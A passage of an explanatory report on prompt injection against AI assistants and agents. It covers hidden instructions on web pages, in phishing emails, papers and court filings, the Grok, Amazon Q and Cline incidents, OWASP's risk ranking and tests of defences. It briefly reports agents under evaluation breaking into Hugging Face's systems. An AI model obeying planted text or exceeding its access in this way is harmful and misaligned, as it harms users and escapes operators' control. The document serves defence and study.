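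There is no proof that a real agent paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but not in the small amount the page requested. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the page requested the same fee from human visitors. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another of its AI-generated incident entries, nevertheless records financial losses.

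Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 examples of web injections in 2026. Four sought money through a subscription, a donation, the purchase of a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 transfer. In another, a page selling military-style glasses contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 describes such attacks as "actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed case of one fooling a working ad checker.

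The shoe site is also on Zscaler's list, so adding up the examples from different companies would count some of them twice.

Forcepoint, another security company, found pages set up to trigger a PayPal payment and a donation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint does see the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but this is weak evidence by itself because people copy these texts from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their instances, and they saw no proof of coordination.

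### Hidden instructions in phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that also tried to trick the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked the email, text hidden in it could lead the assistant to present the email as genuine or urgent in its summary of the inbox.

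Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary include a false task of changing a supplier's payment details. Almost the same thing could happen to Maria, the accountant in the earlier example, when her assistant can only summarise. Barracuda did not give the campaign's size and reported no victim whose assistant had followed the hidden instructions.

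Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports a much larger number from the same company, more than a million phishing attacks with hidden text. This number is easy to misread because the hidden text was harmless padding that makes an email look innocent to a filter, not instructions to an assistant.

Researchers have enough phishing emails to count how many contain hidden instructions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analyzed 3.8 million of them, collected between June 2025 and June 2026, but deleted the invisible text beforehand to focus on what victims see. A new study could presumably search the same collection for hidden instructions.

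### Which reports give a rate

| Source | What it searched | What it found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages | Mostly pranks, promotion and deterrence | None; malicious cases up 32% |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 9,676 pages with injections | 8 per million pages |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | 43 attacks | 0.3 per million items |
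| Zhang and colleagues | 196,682 CVs | Hidden keywords and instructions | About 1% of CVs |
| Microsoft | Links to assistants in email | About 50 prompts from 31 companies | None |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | Two campaigns | None |
| Unit 42 | Its own web monitoring data | 12 published examples | None |
| Mascellino, on Barracuda | Phishing emails | One campaign and several examples | None |

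All the reports that give no rate come from companies that sell security products. Their examples are probably real but, as with disclosures, companies with a commercial interest selected them. Google and Microsoft also sell AI assistants, so they also have a reason to reassure people.

Manipulated text is hardest to find where attackers might gain the most from it. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, including most social media. Google acknowledges that people have seen injections there and plans a separate study. A site can also show hidden instructions only to AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page.

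Usually, only users, their service providers and the security companies they hire can see private mail and shared files. Microsoft's search of email covered only links that open an assistant, so it would not have found an attack like EchoLeak, which puts its instructions in the message itself. An attacker who wants one firm's payroll can send a single email to that firm, and none of the large searches would detect it.

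## Incidents in which deployed systems were altered or misled

Operators or courts have published accounts of a few real incidents. Two of the most public involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and both began with an internal change to Grok's standing instructions.

### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things, including a streaming service, video games and baseball (Newsday, 2025). When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok answered about violence against white farmers. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence that South Africa has organised such killings, though Musk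 has promoted the claim.

xAI published an explanation late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday attributes the change to an employee. xAI's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review suggests the same, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company did not say who was responsible. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them.

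The documented harm is a burst of misleading public posts. xAI didn't say in its statement how many there were or how many people saw them. Golbeck thought that whoever made the change had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up far more often than intended. If so, a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI promised three changes, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. The company admitted that it already had a review process and that someone had circumvented it.

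In an earlier, similar incident in February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI reversed it after users complained.

The day after the South Africa posts began, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the unauthorised prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the text of that prompt comes from Grok itself, and chatbots often invent such things. According to Newsday, the official instructions that xAI published on 15 May also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical"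 and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, so the Holocaust remarks may have resulted from those instructions rather than the unauthorised change.

### Grok and Hitler, July 2025

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Jewish Insider reports that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. The posts were public, but nobody is known to have acted on the suggestions.

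xAI says that nobody intended this. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some software that prepares the bot's input, and the update added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI switched the bot off 16 hours later, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

The company then ran experiments to find out which of the old lines were responsible, and blamed three. These were instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together they made Grok continue in the spirit of the conversation, so when someone tagged it in a thread full of hate speech, it tended to produce more.

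Text from outsiders also influenced Grok's output. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. His explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the old instructions made Grok so compliant, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, added tests and monitoring, and published the new prompt. In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the underlying model had not changed.

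The measures from May did little to prevent it. Requiring someone to review edits to the prompt doesn't help much if a change to other software can alter the prompt. Publishing the official prompt presumably didn't help either, since the model was receiving extra lines. xAI says it tests the whole bot before releasing changes, but its explanation gives no reason why those tests missed this one. Senators later asked the company which checks it had actually introduced after May, in a letter released by the Office of John Hickenlooper.

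### Changes that xAI made on purpose

Over the weekend before the Hitler posts, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions. The new version told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Many people connected this change with the posts, including Czopek, who wrote before xAI released its explanation.

The timing supports xAI's account. The deliberate change was in place by 6 July, while the worst posts came on 8 July, after the faulty update. But the old instructions can't easily explain everything on their own. xAI had presumably used them before, and one of them, the line about being "extremely skeptical", was in the official prompt in May. Grok did not call itself MechaHitler then. The old and new lines together may have been worse than either set alone. xAI published the three lines it considered responsible, but no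 results that would settle this.

Deliberate changes can also shift a chatbot's answers without causing a scandal. The Decoder describes a test in which the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through developer access, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but answered when given the prompt of 6 July. Between those dates, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for saying that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, and promised to fix it. The newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right.

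In mid-July xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, for a different reason. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Nobody had planted that material to manipulate the model. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and published the change.

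These cases belong in different categories. In May, by xAI's account, someone altered the prompt against the company's wishes, which is prompt manipulation in the ordinary sense. The July update was an accident, although it damaged the system's integrity just as much. The political changes were xAI's own policy, so they did not violate the operator's wishes. They could still mislead a user who expected a neutral answer, and that user would find it harder to get a correction because the company has no reason to treat its own decision as a fault.

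Published prompts make such decisions visible, but they don't reveal everything that shapes a system's answers. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have changed Grok's answers by other means, such as further training.

### A destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

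Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to VS Code, a popular code editor. In July 2025 an outsider put a malicious prompt into an official release of this extension. Press reports at the time described the prompt as an order to delete users' files and cloud resources.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker got in through Amazon's build system. The system held an access token, or digital key, with more permissions over the extension's public code than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

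The attack failed because of a mistake in the attacker's code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, when a user opened the extension, the code ran and tried to call Amazon's command-line assistant, but a syntax error stopped the call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the code therefore changed nothing in any customer's systems. Because the call failed, the incident also gives no evidence on whether the model would have followed the attacker's instructions.

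AWS cancelled the token, removed the code and released a clean version, 1.85.0. It told customers to stop using every copy of 1.84.0, since the malicious code was still in them. Its bulletin doesn't say how many people had installed that version or how long it was available.

TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) preserves the first version of the bulletin, which was revised within two days. The first version said that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that end users were not affected. The revised version states that the malicious code went out with the extension. Both versions say that nobody suffered damage, which may well be correct, but a reader of the first would not have known that the code was on customers' machines.

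INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at only 5.1 out of 10. That score makes sense for code that could not work, but it poorly reflects how close Amazon's customers came to losing their files.

### The Cline package

In February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, another coding assistant, and this time the software ran on users' computers. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) is an unusually frank account of the incident.

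On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports on its GitHub page. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked, so a hostile report could make it run an attacker's commands. Cline had limited what the agent could do to the company's code, but the agent shared temporary storage with the system that built new releases. An attacker could use that storage to reach the keys for publishing Cline's software.

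The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its keys. It deleted the wrong key for npm, a public service from which developers install software, and left the exposed one working. The company had checked a management page that listed no active keys, but the page didn't show the exposed key.

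On 17 February someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0, which was available for about eight hours. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without users' permission. Cline replaced the version and cancelled the key the same morning.

Cline doesn't say how many users were affected. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) repeats the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. This isn't a count of people, since automated systems also download packages and one person may download a package several times. Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the unauthorised version had some effect.

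According to Cline, nobody accessed user data and OpenClaw poses no security risk. The incident still does not seem entirely harmless, because it left people with an AI agent on their computers that they had not chosen to install. However, the attacker could have used the same access to distribute something much worse.

Prompt injection is the most likely explanation for how the attacker obtained the key, but this is not completely certain. Cline says that the flaw exposed the key and credits Khan with finding signs of intrusion in the release system, but the post-mortem doesn't identify the hostile bug report or the person who used it.

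Cline has since removed AI agents from this kind of work. Any future automation will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. The company also stopped using long-lasting npm keys, now tests whether old keys have stopped working, and is setting up a formal process for handling reports from researchers.

### Hidden text in research papers

Some researchers and job applicants hide instructions in documents that an AI system may help to judge. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, usually in white or very small type, were for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment.

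The authors themselves disagreed about the hidden text. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called it inappropriate and said that the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning. The conference treated hidden requests for a good review as scientific misconduct, although it also prohibited reviewers from using AI to write their reviews. Nikkei did not show that any paper had received a better review because of the text.

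The Waseda defence is somewhat convincing if the text only exposes a reviewer who breaks the rules, as a request for an odd but harmless word would. A request for praise also benefits the author, so it is hard to see as only a test.

### Hidden text in court filings

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion on 24 July 2026 that contained tiny white text. The text told AI systems to agree with the motion and to work towards reversing a decision by the court's clerk. 404 Media confirmed this by downloading the filings from the court's website, as it reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the case number as AAN-CV-25-6066141-S.

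The court found the hidden text without any AI tool. According to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026), Judge Walter Spader was reading on paper when he noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more white space than the others. He ordered Elliott to explain. Elliott then filed more documents with hidden text, though these contained only jokes and a link to a video.

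Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts that Elliott admitted placing the original text on purpose. Elliott called it an "audit" to find out whether the court used AI to review filings, and argued in an email to 404 Media that nobody would have discovered the instruction if the court used no AI. But a person did discover it, and an audit would not have needed to tell the AI to take Elliott's side.

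The attempt did not affect any ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Judge Spader nevertheless punished it in a decision of 6 August, which *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length. The judge compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side could not see or answer. Connecticut's recent rule on AI requires people to check an AI system's output but does not cover tampering with its input, so the judge relied on the general duty of good faith and the court's power to protect its own proceedings.

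Elliott can no longer file electronically and must bring paper documents to the clerk's office, but the lawsuit continues. Elliott objected that very light text could survive printing and become readable when the clerk scans the page. This is possible for pale grey text but hardly possible for white text on white paper.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed and ignored them. A model's later description of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached a decision, and one trial provides little evidence of how an AI tool would treat a stronger case.

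Judge Spader cited a Brazilian ruling as support. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, punished lawyers for white text in a claim worth R$842,500 (Sagin, *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, 2026). The text instructed any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged (Elias, Matias Advogados, *Institutional AI and Sanctions*, 2026), which suggests that it was aimed at the opposing side's lawyers. The court's own tool, Galileu, flagged the text to the judge (AI Incident Database, *Galileo*, 2026). The penalty was 10% of the claim, or about R$84,000.

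Galileu also detected hidden text in a case in Bahia, where the court fined a lawyer in July 2026, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). Cases found this way include only failed attempts.

### Outside text, inside access and ordinary failures

| Incident | Who supplied the text | How it reached the system | Ordinary control that failed | Documented harm |
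|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone with inside access | Edit to the system prompt | Review of prompt changes | Misleading public posts for several hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, by accident | Software update | Testing before release | Antisemitic and violent posts during a 16-hour fault |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Outsider with a powerful token | Official software release | Limits on the token, checks before release | None, according to AWS |
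| Cline, 2026 | Probably an outsider | Public bug report | Handling of reports, replacement of keys | Unwanted software; about 4,000 downloads |
| Research papers, 2025 | Authors | Hidden text in papers | Not established | No changed review shown |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Litigant | Hidden text in filings | None | None |
| Parauapebas, 2026 | Lawyers | Hidden text in a claim | None | None |

The authors and litigants needed only a document that someone else would process. The Cline attack probably began as simply, with a public bug report. The Grok changes required access to xAI's own systems. The Amazon Q attack falls in between, because the attacker was an outsider who had obtained an insider's powers.

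In every incident that put altered instructions or software into a product, an ordinary control had also failed. A properly limited token would have kept the attacker out of Amazon's code, whatever the model would have done with the prompt. After installing a vulnerable agent, Cline could still have prevented the unauthorised release by reading Khan's report or, later, by deleting the right key. The court filings caused no documented harm, partly because people were still checking the documents or, in Brazil, a tool was checking them and reporting to a judge.

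A model that resists hostile text better would have helped in only some of these cases. It might have stopped the attack on Cline, though an attacker could have kept trying with new bug reports. It would probably not have prevented the South Africa posts, since Grok was following instructions from the part of the prompt that models are trained to prioritize.

The Connecticut filing is the only one of these cases decided in August 2026 or later. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) classifies it as a hazard instead of an incident because it has no confirmed victim. The October phishing campaign that Barracuda reported has no confirmed victim either.

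## What incident counts and surveys of practitioners say

A handful of well-documented cases can't show how prompt manipulation compares with the other dangers of large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, attempted that comparison in August 2026 in the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. People who build, attack and defend such systems for a living ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents.

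### How OWASP built its ranking

Earlier versions of the list relied entirely on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a type of risk. About 14% of the records lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639.

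The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of experts, but they wanted the data to move a risk up or down where the two sources differed widely. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to affect the decisions.

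OWASP probably didn't just average the positions. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the final list. If it was second on both counts, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. OWASP may have combined scores instead, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Either way, the vote put prompt injection at the top despite its lower rank by incidents.

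Many of the people behind the list have a commercial interest in it. Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...*. OWASP names WitnessAI, Zenity and PromptArmor, which all sell AI security, among its sponsors and supporters. The vote still has some value, because someone who defends a bank's assistant every day may know of attacks that never reach a public database. But people whose work focuses on attackers may underrate failures that don't involve one.

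### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern to prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count, the widest gap on the list. It placed seventh overall, two places higher than in 2025.

OWASP's category covers any wrong or misleading output that is believable enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists ambiguous prompts, biased data and hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) among its causes. None of these requires an attacker. In a hypothetical case from Invicti that involves no manipulation, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

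The high count for misinformation therefore suggests that people and programs often act on wrong answers, not that manipulated models often spread falsehoods. An attacker who plants a false answer needs people or programs to act on it.

The same data rank failures by number of incidents and don't measure cost, so they don't support the conclusion in Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. One stolen customer database could cost more than a thousand incidents that each waste an afternoon.

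Votes and incidents also agreed closely on excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

### What goes into an incident record

Some of OWASP's "incidents" may not have harmed anyone. Vulnerability databases include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, with a record number in 2025. Many of them are in the ordinary software around a model.

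Unlike a vulnerability database, a database of harms can include a chatbot's false answer, which would hardly ever get a vulnerability number. Misinformation's position in the incident ranking must therefore depend partly on how many records OWASP took from each kind of database. If OWASP had added a second database of harms, misinformation would probably have ranked higher still, even though the same incidents would have occurred.

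Sorting the records is also difficult. The usual forms for reporting a software flaw have no field for whether a language model was involved, and the standard categories describe how the code failed. The Cline attack probably began with a hostile bug report that an AI agent read, and it ended with an unauthorised package on developers' computers. A classifier could reasonably file it under prompt injection, excessive agency or supply chain, OWASP's category for compromised components. Classifiers also make mistakes. In Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub, human reviewers rejected nearly everything the AI classifier had labelled as an attack. OWASP's classifiers had an easier task, because every record already described a problem, but even a modest error rate could move a risk by a place or two in the ranking.

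Errors can enter an incident record before anyone classifies it. For example, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, another AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that "over 50 companies" planted instructions in assistants' memory. Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the summary seems to give the number of prompts as the number of companies.

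The same entry classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, because Microsoft tracked actual attempts. But Microsoft never measured whether any assistant's recommendation changed. The monitor classified the hidden text in the Connecticut lawsuit as a hazard because it had no confirmed victim, and Microsoft's finding would be a hazard by the same standard. The monitor's entries on GrafanaGhost and on web pages containing payment requests for agents also overstated the harm supported by the evidence. These are only three entries, and OWASP may have used a different database, but anyone who counts such records without reading the original reports will probably overestimate the harm.

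### Surveys of organisations

AI security incidents are extremely common, if companies' own answers are right. Cisco's *A HAL 9000 Survival Guide* (2025) reports that 86% of the organisations in its 2025 survey had experienced one in the previous 12 months. In October 2026, the email security vendor IRONSCALES surveyed 501 IT and cybersecurity professionals in the United States. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving an agent.

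Such broad questions cover very different events. An employee who pastes customer records into a public chatbot has probably caused an "AI-related security incident". Agents can also cause one without being manipulated. Cross describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, using a previously unknown flaw they had found. None of these percentages measures how many organisations have suffered a prompt injection.

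The figures on safeguards mostly measure how prepared organisations feel, not what they have installed:

| Figure | What it measures | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Have the resources and expertise for full AI security assessments | Cisco, 2025 |
| 29% | Say they are prepared to secure the agents they deploy | Cisco, 2026 |
| 11% | Have security tools designed specifically to protect AI | Teleport or IBM |

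The 29% comes from Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, and the 11% from AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report*, which credits Teleport and IBM together. The 11% comes closest to counting actual safeguards, but it could understate or overstate how many companies are well protected. A company can protect itself well without a special product, for example by not letting its assistant send email, or it can buy one and set it up badly. All the sponsors sell security products, so findings that customers are unprepared help their sales.

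### The 73% figure

Several websites repeat that 73% of AI systems in use are vulnerable to prompt injection. AI for Orgs credits the number to Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, and others credit it to OWASP's 2026 list. AppSec Santa credits SQ Magazine and describes the number as the share of systems that showed exposure in security audits. Companies choose which systems to have audited, so even if that figure is correct, it might not apply to AI systems in general.

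OWASP is an unlikely source for the number, because finding the share of deployed systems that are vulnerable requires testing a sample of them, and a vote or a set of incident records can't replace that. Cisco is more plausible because it describes its report as covering the evolution of prompt injection and jailbreaks, but that doesn't establish that the number came from there. No original study has turned up that explains which systems were tested, by whom and with what attacks.

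The figure for the share of vulnerable systems should be discarded. It would mean little anyway without details of the attacks used and the effort behind them. Attackers in Gray Swan's competition beat every model they faced, so the share might be close to 100% with enough effort, but it could be very low if testers tried only a few old attacks.

### Why so few prompt injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible for the best-protected companies, because newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones did, and Microsoft and Salesforce fixed serious flaws before the public heard of them.

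Attributing a low incident count to defenders' hard work against a great danger is too convenient an argument for keeping prompt injection in first place. A high count would also be taken as evidence of great danger, so no count could justify a lower ranking.

The explanation also fits poorly with what OWASP's own people say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OWASP's Ariel Fogel calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". The explanation and these comments could both be right if companies limit what a fooled model can do, because successful attacks would then cause no loss worth reporting. But if only 29% of organisations feel ready to secure their agents, strong defences can't explain why the databases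 record so few successful attacks on the other 71%.

Under-reporting might lower the incident counts. Victims who notice a theft have little reason to publish it, and some weaknesses, such as those in Claude for Chrome, never get an official record. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn a national response team when someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But Constantin notes that the Act covers products, not how customers deploy agents. A firm that gave its assistant far too much access and lost its payroll file would not have to report the loss under this law.

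Incident databases probably record some prompt injections under another name. Two months before the Top 10, OWASP published a separate report on agents, based on vulnerability records, vendors' notices and breach reports. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives the report's main finding in its headline, which is hard to reconcile with prompt injection falling outside the top ten by incidents. The agent report covers a narrower set of systems, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could depend on whether databases classify an incident by how it began or how it ended. If hostile text leads an agent to leak a password, the case could be recorded as sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency as easily as prompt injection, and incidents support a high rank for both of those categories.

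The remaining possibility is that few criminals have tried prompt manipulation so far. Stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work, so an attacker who makes money that way has no need to learn how a stranger's AI assistant behaves. The large searches of the web and GitHub found very few attempts at theft, which supports this explanation. But those searches could not cover private email, where a careful attacker would probably go.

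These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Many blocked attempts in companies' logs, and more thefts at poorly protected firms | Few thefts even at firms with weak protection and many attempts |
| Under-reporting | Investigators find unknown thefts in the old logs of randomly chosen firms | Thorough searches of such logs find almost nothing |
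| Filed under another cause | Many recorded leaks and harmful actions turn out to have begun with hostile text | Few of them did |
| Little criminal interest | Few attempts in private mail and shared files, as on the public web | Many attempts there |

Email providers and the companies that sell assistants could settle much of this by publishing how many manipulation attempts they see, how many succeed, and how they count both. A count of blocked attempts alone would not be enough, because a filter could reach a high count by blocking harmless messages.

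On present evidence, misfiling and a lack of criminal interest probably explain more of the low count than strong defence does. There is direct evidence for both, while the case for strong defence rests mainly on defenders' own claims. Incidents are almost certainly under-reported, but nobody can say by how much. The misfiling explanation would be the easiest to test, because OWASP already has the 6,639 records and a few reviewers could trace a random sample back to how each incident began.

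## Tests of safeguards that help a model resist manipulation

If strong defences explain part of the low incident count, tests should show them working. Developers have three main ways to make a model harder to manipulate. They train it to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, mark outside text before the model reads it, and run separate detectors that look for hostile text or dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, attackers' success rates ranged from 0% to 57%, depending on the setting, the attacker and whether the detectors were on.

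### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They created training conversations in which a less trusted source gave the model an instruction. They trained the model to follow instructions that were compatible with what the operator wanted, such as a customer's request for an answer in Spanish, and to respond as though conflicting instructions were not there. The trained version of GPT-3.5 protected its system prompt much better and resisted some kinds of attack that were not in its training data. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

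OpenAI still ranks instructions by source, but it has now also trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models so that it can find and fix weaknesses before release (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). One reason was that its latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests, so OpenAI could no longer learn much from them. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

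In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high, according to TechRepublic. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, so it failed on about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35.

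The ranking probably works better against direct attacks because the conflict between instructions is clearer. A user who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules is contradicting the operator, whereas an instruction in an email may be one that the user wants followed. The attacks in the two tests may also have differed in strength, so the gap between the results doesn't measure exactly how much the clearer conflict helps.

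The fall in the indirect rate from 3.77% to 2.87% looks like progress, if OpenAI used the same test both times. But if OpenAI trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, a different attacker might succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

### Marking untrusted text

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed spotlighting, which changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The simplest version puts a marker at each end of the text. A stronger version puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of a long document is marked. A third version converts the whole text into a code that only the more capable models can read reliably. In their experiments with GPT models, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect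 on the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

Chat formats now routinely mark some text with role markers. But Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label. Marking therefore works best when the model is also trained to understand what the marks mean.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that defences with published attack success rates near zero later failed against attackers who adapted to them. Anthropic cites the paper as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks, which "can provide a false sense of security". It has tested its recent models against attackers that learn.

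### What detectors add

A detector is a separate program, often another AI model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses both types. Its "probes" inspect tool results, such as a web page or a file, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Another detector blocks tool calls that could be dangerous. If a hostile email contains an instruction to send out the payroll file, the probes may catch the email and the other detector may stop the file from being sent. Both are on in auto mode, which is now the default setting in the coding assistant Claude Code.

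Anthropic published these results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026:

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts, detectors off | Successful attempts, detectors on | Scenarios beaten, detectors off | Scenarios beaten, detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
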